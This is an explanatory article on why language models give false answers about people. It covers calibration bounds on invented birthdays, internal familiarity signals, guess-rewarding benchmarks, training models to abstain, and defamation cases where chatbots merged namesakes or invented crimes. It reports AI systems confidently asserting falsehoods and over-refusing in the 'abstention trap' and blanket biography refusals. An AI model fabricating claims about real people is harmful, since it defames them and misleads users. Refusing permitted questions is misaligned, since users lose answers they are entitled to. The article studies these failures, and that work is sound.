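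### Newer models

GPT-4o came out in 2024. The audit tested the other seven models, including GPT-5, only on famous people and invented names, so the study has no direct evidence on how models from late 2026 would perform on ordinary participants.

The results that depend on names probably still apply to newer models, which can infer gender or language from a name at least as well as GPT-4o could. More training doesn't make a name like "Katrin" indicate an occupation. Recall is harder to predict. NameRank scores rose quickly with newer training text for working researchers but barely at all for people who appeared only in a long list of authors. Someone with a few scattered mentions is more like the second group, so the low scores for occupation and employer may have risen only a little.

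A newer model may also decline to answer more often. The audit tested GPT-4o through a programming interface, which applies fewer safety filters than the ChatGPT website. A person who types their own name into a chatbot today may therefore get a refusal or an answer from a web search instead of the guess the audit would have recorded.

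## Birthdays of unknown people: why models invent answers

A chatbot that doesn't know someone's birthday often gives a date instead of saying so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

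### Birthdays that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, but birthdays follow no such patterns, so the birth dates of a million other people don't help it work out Hollerbeck's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) derives a minimum rate at which a pretrained model should get facts of this kind wrong, even if its training text contains no errors.

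The argument applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability appear in real text about that often, on average. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because, if a model gave a group of statements too much probability overall, scaling that probability down would reduce its loss.

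Suppose a model's training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Famous people's birthdays are repeated, but 20 million of the statements are the only one for that person. Alan Turing devised a method that uses the share of items seen only once in a sample, here 20%, to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. So if users ask about people as often as the text states their birthdays, about 20% of questions will be about someone whose birthday the text never gave. The sources nearly always give a date, so a calibrated model nearly always gives one too, and for these people its guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

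The 2025 paper extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of birthday statements, s is the share of them that are one-offs, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364) and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. In the example, s is 0.2, the second term is about 0.005 and the third is about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. The paper also proves that some calibrated model would be wrong no more than about 20% of the time, so the minimum is close to the best achievable rate. With only 100,000 statements, the third term would be 0.33 and the formula would no longer give a minimum above zero.

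The proof assumes that:

- every statement in the training text is true
- each birthday is random and independent of the others
- there is only one way to write each date
- people come up in questions as often as in the training text.

The 18% is an average over questions about both famous and obscure people. The model in the example could always be right about Albert Einstein and almost always wrong about people outside its training text, such as the retired bus driver. Hollerbeck's date appears once, on her CV, so a model with perfect memory would get it right. The formula still counts her CV because the number of dates that appear only once indicates how many other people's dates are missing from the text. Real models fail to store many facts they process only once, which adds errors beyond this minimum.

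Kalai and colleagues derive the result by comparing two tasks, producing a valid answer and judging whether a given answer is valid:

error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable answers. The model itself is the judge, and it accepts any answer to which it gives a probability above 1/E. For an unknown birthday, a model can do no better than give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below 1/E, or 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and misjudges the half of the test answers that are valid. With two acceptable answers, the true date and "I don't know", the minimum error rate is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. Random guessing would be wrong 99.7% of the time.

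### Limits of the statistical argument

Models can avoid inventing facts, although the title of the 2023 paper suggests otherwise. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to all others would never invent a birthday. Kalai and colleagues accept this and apply their result only to calibrated models fresh from pretraining. Post-training can reduce the errors by making a model decline to answer more often than writers do in its training text, but this makes the model less calibrated. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred answers) and less so afterwards.

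Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model which produces statements absent from its training text will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training text alone doesn't remove the problem. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for partly predictable facts such as occupations.

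A bigger limitation for people with a few mentions is that the argument doesn't explain errors on facts that appear more than once. Kalai and Vempala point out that models often invent references, even though most publications appear in several places, such as CVs, websites and indexes. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. If Hollerbeck's birth date appeared on three pages, competition among facts for limited capacity would explain an error better than the argument about facts that appear only once.

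Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They found that the exact influence of one-off facts and calibration varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data, so they draw only qualitative conclusions. The 18% above is therefore not a forecast for any actual chatbot.

### Signals for known and unknown names

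To decline at the right times, a model needs some internal indication that it has nothing stored about a person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such an indication in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They used sparse autoencoders, which split the numbers a model computes into many signals, only a few of which are active at a time.

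The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. At the last token of the name, some signals were active almost only for known subjects and others almost only for unknown ones. The same signals distinguished known from unknown subjects in all four categories. The signal for unknown subjects was active for the invented player Wilson Brown and for the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

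The researchers then changed the signals while the smaller chat model answered 100 questions about unknown subjects. Strengthening the unknown signal made the model refuse almost every time, and it also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that signal from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known signal reduced them slightly, and in one case the model invented details about Wilson Brown where it had originally declined to answer.

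The team found these signals in the version without post-training, so post-training seems to have connected refusals to signals that pretraining had already produced.

The signals also affected recall. The attention that carries a fact from the name to the end of the prompt was weaker for unknown subjects, and strengthening the "unknown" signal weakened that attention even for known subjects.

Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model examined in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Claude declines to speculate by default and answers only when something inhibits this default, as signals for known names can. Claude at first declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but stopped declining when researchers artificially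 added signals of familiarity (IBM, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*).

### Degrees of familiarity

Familiarity can also come in degrees. For *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) collected the names of 1,200 Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly from rarely to frequently viewed Wikipedia pages, and added 240 invented names. Brzezinka then asked twelve models questions in Polish, such as "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence". A probe calculated a familiarity score from the numbers inside the model just before it began to answer.

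In the largest model of each of the four families, the probe scored a real name above an invented one in 86 to 93% of pairs. Spelling may explain part of this result, because a classifier that used only the letters of the names reached 79%. An invented name that looks natural could therefore get a higher familiarity score than it should.

Among real subjects, the score rose with page views in the models adapted to Polish, with average correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. The correlation was at most 0.11 in Gemma-4 and Qwen3, which are not specialised in Polish. Further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another, which suggests that familiarity grows with exposure.

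Brzezinka also changed the familiarity level inside Gemma-4-12B, using 126 athletes. Lowering it increased refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Raising it cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. Random changes of the same size never caused a refusal and often produced garbled text. Each change stayed in place throughout the answer, so the experiment shows that familiarity can control refusals, but not that it normally does.

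### A familiar name with a missing fact

These signals respond mainly to the name, while a question asks for one fact about its bearer. Suppose several newspapers had covered the polluted stream and named Hollerbeck each time, while her birth date still appeared only on her CV. A wrong answer about her birthday could then arise as follows:

1. The model processes her name and the known-name signal becomes active.
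2. This suppresses the tendency to decline.
3. The lookup finds her occupation and the court case, but no birth date.
4. The model still has to produce a next token, and after "She was born on" the most probable continuation is a date.

A model may therefore be more likely to give a confident false answer about a person with a moderate number of mentions than about someone whose name it doesn't recognise.

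For example, when asked about Kalai's doctoral thesis, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title, and DeepSeek and Llama also named the wrong university. But all three titles were plausible for a researcher in his field. The models had apparently learned what he works on and invented the details they lacked.

A model can also recognize a famous subject and get a fact about it wrong. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when tested in Arabic, but changing the recognition signals still had an effect.

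Ferrando and colleagues found a separate signal in an earlier Gemma chat model that might indicate a missing fact. Its strength tended to differ between right and wrong answers, and given one of each, it could be used to tell them apart about 73% of the time. The model had answered all of these questions, so the signal had not been enough to make it decline. On ordinary web text, the same signal responded to phrases about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

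### How often models answer, decline and get it wrong

For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Not all of the questions are about people, but they require a precise answer, as a question about a birthday does.

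The team also tried a simple check. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the check replaced them with "I don't know". The published scores imply these rates, give or take a percentage point:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
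| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but it almost never declined to answer, so it got nearly all the others wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 answered far fewer correctly and had a slightly higher error rate. Developers have since released stronger models, so current error rates may be lower.

The check should work well for invented birthdays if the guesses vary, as they did for Kalai. It won't catch a default answer that a model repeats every time. The check also made each model lose some right answers.

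The rates can be much worse for obscure people. Brzezinka asked the largest model in each family about 240 real and 80 invented subjects, five times each, and had another model judge the answers. Qwen3-14B was right most of the time for only 7 of the 240 real subjects, and PLLuM-12B for 25. Bielik-11B was right in 6% of answers about the least viewed tenth of subjects and 68% about the most viewed tenth. None of these three models ever declined to answer, even for invented names, although their familiarity scores separated real names from invented ones fairly well.

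Gemma-4-12B did decline to answer, in 44% of responses about real subjects and 62% about invented ones. It refused 52 to 64% of the time for real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% for cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a general caution about biographies, in addition to any signal that the model recognizes the subject. Its other answers were still unreliable, and it was mostly right about only 13 of the 149 subjects it answered on. These are fairly small models and the questions were in Polish, so larger chatbots would probably do better.

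### Why scoring favours a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even a random birthday, with a 1/365 chance of being right, scores more on average than declining to answer. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may select the one that guesses.

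Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave a little, but under its marking instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with factual errors.

Their comparison of two smaller OpenAI models on SimpleQA illustrates the problem:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
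|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to make its best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini gave more right answers than GPT-5-mini on the normal test, but it also made more than three times as many errors. When both models had to guess, their error rates were almost the same, so GPT-5-mini's lower error rate on the normal test came mostly from declining to answer. Most of the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong. Guessing on them raised its right answers by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56.

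A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If each error costs L points, the average score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, and a random birthday costs it almost 3 points on average. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that models can adjust. The four leading models did decline more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

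The incentive to guess varies by question. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that guessing always raises the expected score on multiple-choice tests, but does so on open questions only if the model has some useful information. A birthday question resembles a multiple-choice test with 365 options. A question about Hollerbeck's prize has no such list, so a model with no useful information would gain almost nothing by guessing.

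The argument also doesn't show how much of the problem comes from public tests. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer even though this lowered its accuracy, so developers can resist the incentive those tests create. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limit, that users seldom specify how confident a chatbot should be before it answers.

### Training models to decline

The same incentive can operate directly during post-training. *KARL* (2026) reports an experiment that rewarded a model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Accuracy improved, but the model no longer declined any questions and gave many false answers.

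Rewarding "I don't know" can make a model decline too often. This type of training compares several answers to the same question and favours those with above-average rewards. Early on, many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals. If a refusal earns even slightly more than a wrong answer, training always favours the refusal in those groups. The model may then learn to decline before it has learned to answer questions it could get right. *KARL* calls this the "abstention trap" and tries to avoid it by first training the model to explore what it can answer, then adjusting which questions it declines.

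The size of the reward for declining to answer also matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards could cut wrong answers considerably without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models.

Teaching a model the missing facts is not a reliable alternative. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information first reduced hallucinations but later increased them. A developer who added thousands of birthdays this way might make the model more likely to invent others.

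Reasoning before answering can also reduce errors by helping a model retrieve stored facts, as Calderon and colleagues found. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports that GPT-5 still hallucinates, but significantly less, especially when reasoning. If the weights don't hold a birth date, reasoning can't recover it and can at most lead the model to decline.

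## Mistaken identity: people who share a name or a news story

A chatbot can attach a crime to an innocent person in at least three ways. Hollerbeck's pages, with one addition, provide an example of each:

- **Merging namesakes.** A second Katrin Hollerbeck is a ski racer serving a ban for doping, and the chatbot reports that the hydrologist is serving the ban.
- **Swapping roles.** The chatbot reports that a court fined Hollerbeck for polluting the stream, and not the owner of the dry-cleaning firm.
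- **Adding an invented event.** The chatbot gives her correct occupation and county, then describes a fraud conviction that no court ever handed down.

The first two errors are conflation, because the ban and the fine are real but were imposed on someone else. The third is an invented claim surrounded by true details. One answer can contain more than one of these.

The law review article *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) sorts false accusations in a similar way and calls the merging of two people "libel by juxtaposition". Its categories also include true statements that leave out something essential, such as reporting a criminal charge without mentioning that the court dismissed it.

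### True sentences about no single person

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studies the first error with AmbigBio, a set of 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. For each name, Chiang and Lee gave five chat models the five Wikipedia passages that matched it best and asked for a biography based only on those passages. The test therefore measures how well a model distinguishes between people in the text it is given, not what it recalls from its weights.

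One of the Llama 2 models wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Dick Hanley the swimmer was born in 1936, but it was a different Dick Hanley, from American football, who died in 1970. A biography of John Hemming combined details from three men with that name: an explorer's birth and childhood, a second man's school and a third man's physics degree.

A common scoring method, FActScore, misses this kind of error. It splits a biography into short statements and checks each one separately against Wikipedia:

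FActScore = supported statements / all statements

"Dick Hanley was born in 1936" is true of one Dick Hanley and "Dick Hanley died in 1970" is true of the other, so the biography scores 100%. Chiang and Lee's corrected version, D-FActScore, adds two steps:

1. Split the biography into short statements, as before.
2. Group the statements that a reader would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the person on Wikipedia who best fits each group.
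4. Check every statement in the group against that person's page alone.

The score is again the share of supported statements. For the John Hemming biography, it falls from 100% to 71%.

Paid annotators applied both methods to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People actually described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
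| Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion weights | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns are averages per biography. Llama's biographies always seemed to be about one person but often described two or more. ChatGPT usually wrote about each person separately. The older method also ranked Llama above Tulu because Llama copied more sentences word for word from the source passages. The corrected method reversed the order.

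A larger model didn't help much. When software scored biographies for all 500 names, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored less than 2 percentage points higher than the 13-billion-parameter version. It included more people in each biography but still failed to separate them. The software's scores were up to 8 points higher than the annotators', so they probably understate how much the models merged different people.

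The passages kept their Wikipedia titles, such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which made it somewhat easier for the models to distinguish people who share a name. Staff pages and race results don't have labels like this to identify the person.

### Questions with two right answers

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested models with single questions instead of biographies. Its dataset has 36,098 questions about people, places and other things that share a name. Each question comes with documents that support at least two different answers. One question is when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy served from 1929 to 1930.

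GPT-4 gave both men's dates under their full names. The smallest Llama 2 model answered that Senator Grundy had served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. Lee and colleagues sort the answers into five types:

- A complete answer gives every valid answer with the right full name.
- A partial answer does this for only some of the people.
- An ambiguous answer gives one valid answer without showing whose it is.
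- A merged answer gives several answers as if they belonged to one person.
- In the remaining type, the model gives no answer.

GPT-4 gave complete answers to about 38% of the questions, and Mistral, a model with 7 billion weights, did so for about 33%. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the figures to 58% and 43%.

The namesakes caused most of the difficulty. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards pairing the right answer with the right name, models scored 0.70 to 0.80 when given only one relevant document. None reached 0.5 when given documents about several namesakes. GPT-4's score fell further, from 0.47 to 0.36, when some of the documents came from an ordinary search and didn't contain an answer.

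The 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 did worse than the 7-billion-weight version. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models already know more about some of the namesakes, which may bias them towards particular answers. If so, what a model learned in training can interfere even when the correct documents are in the prompt. But the 13-billion-weight version also wrote much shorter answers, which left less room to describe a second person.

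The study's count of mergers includes other kinds of answers, because the sorting software labelled as merged any answer that fitted none of the other four types. Some of these answers named one person properly and left another unnamed. The models in both studies date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would probably separate the two senators much more often.

### How one name leads to two people

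When a model answers a question about either of the two women named Katrin Hollerbeck from its weights, it starts from the same name tokens, so it can combine one woman's occupation with the other's medal.

A chatbot asked about a shared name is more likely to describe the better-known woman. Suppose 1,000 training sentences give a Katrin Hollerbeck's occupation, 950 as ski racer and 50 as hydrologist. A model that has learned these proportions gives "ski racer" a probability of 95%. If the chatbot always picks the most probable continuation, it answers "ski racer" every time, and it would do the same if the split were 600 to 400. The real hydrologist is mentioned only five times, so the model may have stored nothing about her that would affect its answer.

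That produces a biography of the wrong woman, which is misleading but consistent. A merger needs facts from both. Suppose a model writes four facts and each has an independent 80% chance of coming from the ski racer. The chance that the biography mixes the two women is

1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴ ≈ 59%

Real models should do better than this, because each sentence they write becomes context for the next. But a user can also cause a model to merge two people by adding a detail meant to help. If someone asks about "Katrin Hollerbeck, the hydrologist", the model may combine the correct occupation from the prompt with someone else's doping ban from its weights.

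This explanation follows from how recall works in smaller models, and direct evidence for it is limited. Chiang and Lee expected fame to matter in their test too. They looked at biographies that described only one person even though the passages covered several namesakes, and compared the namesakes' Wikipedia page views. The models picked the most-viewed person in only 45 to 55% of cases. The passages covered 2.2 namesakes on average, so a random choice would have picked that person about as often.

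The two results are compatible because the passages gave a famous person and an obscure one similar amounts of space, while training text gives the famous person far more. So fame probably matters most when a chatbot answers without searching. Models were slightly less confident about footballers who share a name, but that doesn't show whether this is true, because lower confidence doesn't indicate which footballer a model was answering about.

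### Two men called Battle

Jeffery Battle, who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and runs a business called "The Aerospace Professor", sued Microsoft in July 2023. According to his complaint, which Browning quotes, a Bing search for "Jeffery Battle" produced a short biography above the results. The biography correctly described his company, Air Force service, teaching post and three degrees, then added, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison".

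The prison sentence was given to Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 2001. The two men spell their first names differently, but search engines routinely match similar spellings. The word "However" made the mistake worse by presenting the prison sentence as a surprising turn in one man's life.

The biography contains about nine separate facts, six about the lecturer and three about the other man. A checker with accurate pages on both men would give it a FActScore of 100% and a D-FActScore of 67%. Even the lower figure makes the error look moderate, because the method gives a terrorism conviction the same weight as a business degree.

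The mistake probably came from retrieval, with the model combining accurate pages that Bing had found about each man. The text appeared on a search page and linked to the Wikipedia article about the other man, and the lecturer's own website gives details of his career.

Battle reported the error several times. The complaint alleges that the text disappeared and then returned at other addresses. No court has decided whether Microsoft is liable. In October 2024, the US District Court for the District of Maryland, in *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), sent his claims to private arbitration and paused the lawsuit. Battle had held a Microsoft account since 2003, and the account's terms require arbitration of disputes about Bing. According to Microsoft, he also clicked to accept an updated version of those terms in October 2023, three months after he sued. Browning's 2026 article still describes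 the dispute as in arbitration.

### The whistleblower named as the culprit

In the second kind of error, nobody needs to share a name. The people are connected because they appear in the same story.

Brian Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, in November 2022. Years earlier he had exposed bribery at Securency, a banknote printing company that then belonged to Australia's central bank. Members of the public told him that ChatGPT's output named him as a guilty party, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). The question was about his role in the scandal, according to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2024). ChatGPT's answer apparently described him as "involved in the payment of bribes". It also included the claim that he had gone to prison.

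Much of this was accurate. The scandal happened, agents of the company bribed foreign officials, and Hood was part of the story. Only his role was wrong, and the false prison term followed from that error.

The error probably came from the model's weights, since ChatGPT normally answered without searching the web at that time. The related words that Geva and colleagues found at the end of a name suggest how such an error could arise. For Hood, they might include "Securency", "bribery", "Malaysia" and "court". The same words would fit the people who paid the bribes. Only their roles distinguish them from Hood, and a news report may state those roles in a single clause. If the model has stored the words but not the roles, it has to fill in Hood's role, and the person named beside a bribery conviction is usually the offender.

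Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023, the first step towards a defamation case in Australia. Accounts of how the dispute ended differ. Browning writes that Hood decided not to sue, partly because a newer version of ChatGPT correctly described him as the whistleblower. In The Courier's *Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*, Hood called cost "a huge factor". But *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reported that Hood's lawyer confirmed a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the false content. Both accounts could be largely right if OpenAI corrected the answers and Hood then let the matter drop.

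The older version of ChatGPT displayed an error message when users asked about Brian Hood, according to 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five such disputes. A block like this prevents the false answer but doesn't correct the model's weights. If it works by matching the name, it also blocks questions about everyone else named Brian Hood.

### The reporter named as the offender

Martin Bernklau spent decades reporting on trials at the district court in Tübingen, Germany. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to find out how it would present his articles. Copilot called him a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024).

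heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that the crimes were those of defendants in trials Bernklau had covered. Copilot's answer turned the reporter into an offender and combined several unrelated defendants into one man. In a video report transcribed by alugha, the reply to a follow-up question repeated the error, calling it unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family.

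Bernklau's byline probably explains the mix-up. His name appeared on many articles about abuse and fraud, while each defendant appeared in only a few, and German newspapers often withhold defendants' full names. A model that links a crime to the most prominent name on the page would pick the journalist. Judges, lawyers and expert witnesses face the same risk, because their names also appear in reports of many different crimes.

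It is less clear whether the error came from the weights or from retrieval. Copilot can search the web, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 770* notes that Copilot also gave out Bernklau's contact details. Models seldom produce such details from a name alone, so at least part of the answer probably came from a web page. The accusations could have come from retrieved articles, weights trained on the same articles, or both.

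Bernklau sought help from a data protection officer and contacted Microsoft, and the false claims disappeared for a time. According to the AI Incident Database, they reportedly came back. This would be unsurprising if Microsoft had blocked particular answers, because the articles that caused the confusion were accurate and still online.

### The informant given another man's sentence

James Keene's case has gone the furthest of the three. He pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In prison he worked as an FBI informant, gathering evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. A court later convicted Hall, and the authorities expunged Keene's conviction. Keene's memoir about this became the television series *Black Bird*.

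Keene alleges that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, made four false statements about him in May and June 2025. Three followed a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth" and one a search for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive". Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling and lists them:

| Alleged statement | How it compares with the facts in the ruling | Can the claim proceed? |
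|---|---|---|
| Keene is serving life without parole for multiple convictions | False | Yes |
| He is serving life without parole for murdering three women | False | Yes |
| He "was convicted of drug trafficking" | Close to his guilty plea, but leaves out the expungement | No |
| He is serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina | False | Yes |

The life sentence appears to be Hall's. The second statement may also be partly invented, since the ruling calls Hall only a suspected serial killer and mentions no murder convictions. The third resembles what Browning calls libel by omission.

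Each summary cited and linked to a Wikipedia page, so retrieval was involved. According to the ruling, that page did not contain the false statements. Google's system had apparently found a relevant and accurate page, but the model either attributed something in it to the wrong person or added something from its weights. An accurate source in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, as the two studies of shared names also found.

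In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois allowed *Keene v. Google* to go ahead on three of the four statements. Google argued that a notice warns users that the summaries may include mistakes, and that anyone could check the linked page. The judge replied that Keene disputes whether the notice appeared, and that many ordinary users would have no reason to check. At this stage a court has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Google defamed Keene.

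Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026, according to *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report on Bot Mutiny, a website that follows AI lawsuits. Keene alleges that the Butner claim appeared again in June 2026 and that later summaries called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says he never sold guns. He had complained to Google three times in 2025 and alleges that the company apologised each time. Those 2025 complaints matter because the court treats him as a limited public figure, who must prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility that they were. Google had not answered the amended complaint by mid-October.

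### Accusations with no real crime behind them

In the third kind of error, the event never happened. In 2023 a law professor used ChatGPT to research cases of sexual harassment by professors. As Browning recounts, it answered that the law professor Jonathan Turley had been accused of harassing students on a trip to Alaska, and cited a 2018 *Washington Post* article. There was no such trip, accusation or article. ChatGPT got Turley's name and profession right, but placed him at Georgetown University, where he had never taught.

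The error almost certainly came from the model's weights, since no search could have found an article that didn't exist. The request was for examples, each of which needed a professor, a university and a newspaper. A model can supply a plausible name for each without any record that connects them. Turley made the error public in a newspaper column.

The second case began in May 2023, when Fred Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had brought against officials in Washington state. ChatGPT answered that the foundation was suing Mark Walters for embezzling money as its treasurer. Walters is a radio host and gun rights advocate, but he had never held any post at the foundation and the lawsuit didn't mention him. When Riehl asked for the full text, ChatGPT made up a complaint, including the case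 number.

Walters's name again seems to have come from the model's weights, because it could not have come from the real lawsuit. His work probably made his name likely to appear near the foundation's, and Browning notes that this connection made the story more believable. If the name was familiar to the model, that could also have made it less likely to decline to answer, as in the experiments on invented birthdays.

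Walters sued OpenAI and lost in May 2025. The Georgia court found that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, because Riehl had accepted warnings about errors and had received false answers from ChatGPT before. 報新聞 adds that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered any damage. Its review found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026.

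Neither user had asked about the person accused. Turley and Walters could have typed their own names into ChatGPT and received accurate biographies, even though it accused them in answers to other people's questions. This form of the error is probably a greater risk for people with some public profile. To name someone in an invented story, a model has to get from a description to a person, and it rarely produces names with few mentions that way. A retired bus driver with no web presence is unlikely to appear in an answer to someone else's question, but Hollerbeck might appear in one about water pollution in her county.

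### Who answers for the answer

In *Keene v. Google*, Google relied on OpenAI's win against Walters, but Judge Durkin found the two situations different. Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had seen several signs that its answer was false, whereas someone who searches Google for a man's net worth expects a fact. On this reasoning, a person could win a claim over a false sentence on a search page but lose if the same sentence came from a chatbot.

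報新聞 reports that the American activist Robby Starbuck said Meta's chatbot had falsely placed him at the 2021 Capitol riot, and that Meta settled in August 2025 for an undisclosed amount. Starbuck then sued Google over false claims of sexual assault, and a Delaware judge refused to end that case in July 2026. None of the five disputes in the review had led to an award of damages.

The Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction against Google in 2026 over AI Overviews that falsely linked two local publishers to scams. According to UTS (2026), the summaries appeared when users searched for the companies and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam". Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* explains that the court held Google directly responsible because it treated the summaries as Google's own content, not as a list of search results.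 The ruling is preliminary, but *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that two German courts now take this view.

### Why incidents can't give a rate

A handful of lawsuits and news reports don't show how often chatbots mistake one person for another. To calculate a rate, someone would have to know how many answers chatbots give about named people and check a random sample of those answers.

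Many errors probably never come to light. Bernklau found his because he looked himself up, Hood heard about his from the public, and Turley learned of his from a colleague who happened to be researching the subject. Most people don't regularly check what chatbots write about them, and they can't look up an answer that was shown only once, to a stranger. Few of those who do find an error can afford a lawsuit, and private arbitration can keep other cases from becoming public.

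The known cases are also unusually serious, because news outlets are more likely to report a falsely attributed terrorism conviction than a biography that lists another woman's university as Hollerbeck's. Harmless mergers could be far more common than the known cases suggest. Repeated coverage of a few striking stories could also make false accusations seem more common than they are.

AmbigBio can't supply the missing rate either, because Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, each shared by several people with Wikipedia pages. NameRank didn't count biographies of the wrong person separately, and the 303 Europeans who tested GPT-4o didn't ask it for biographies.

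A better study would recruit people at random, plus extra groups of people who have a famous namesake or whose names appear in crime reports. Each person would check several biographies of themselves, some written with web search and some without, and mark every statement as true of them, true of someone else, or true of nobody. The extra groups would show how much a shared name or a news story adds to the risk of mistaken identity, and comparing the biographies written with and without search would show how much of that risk comes from the model's weights.

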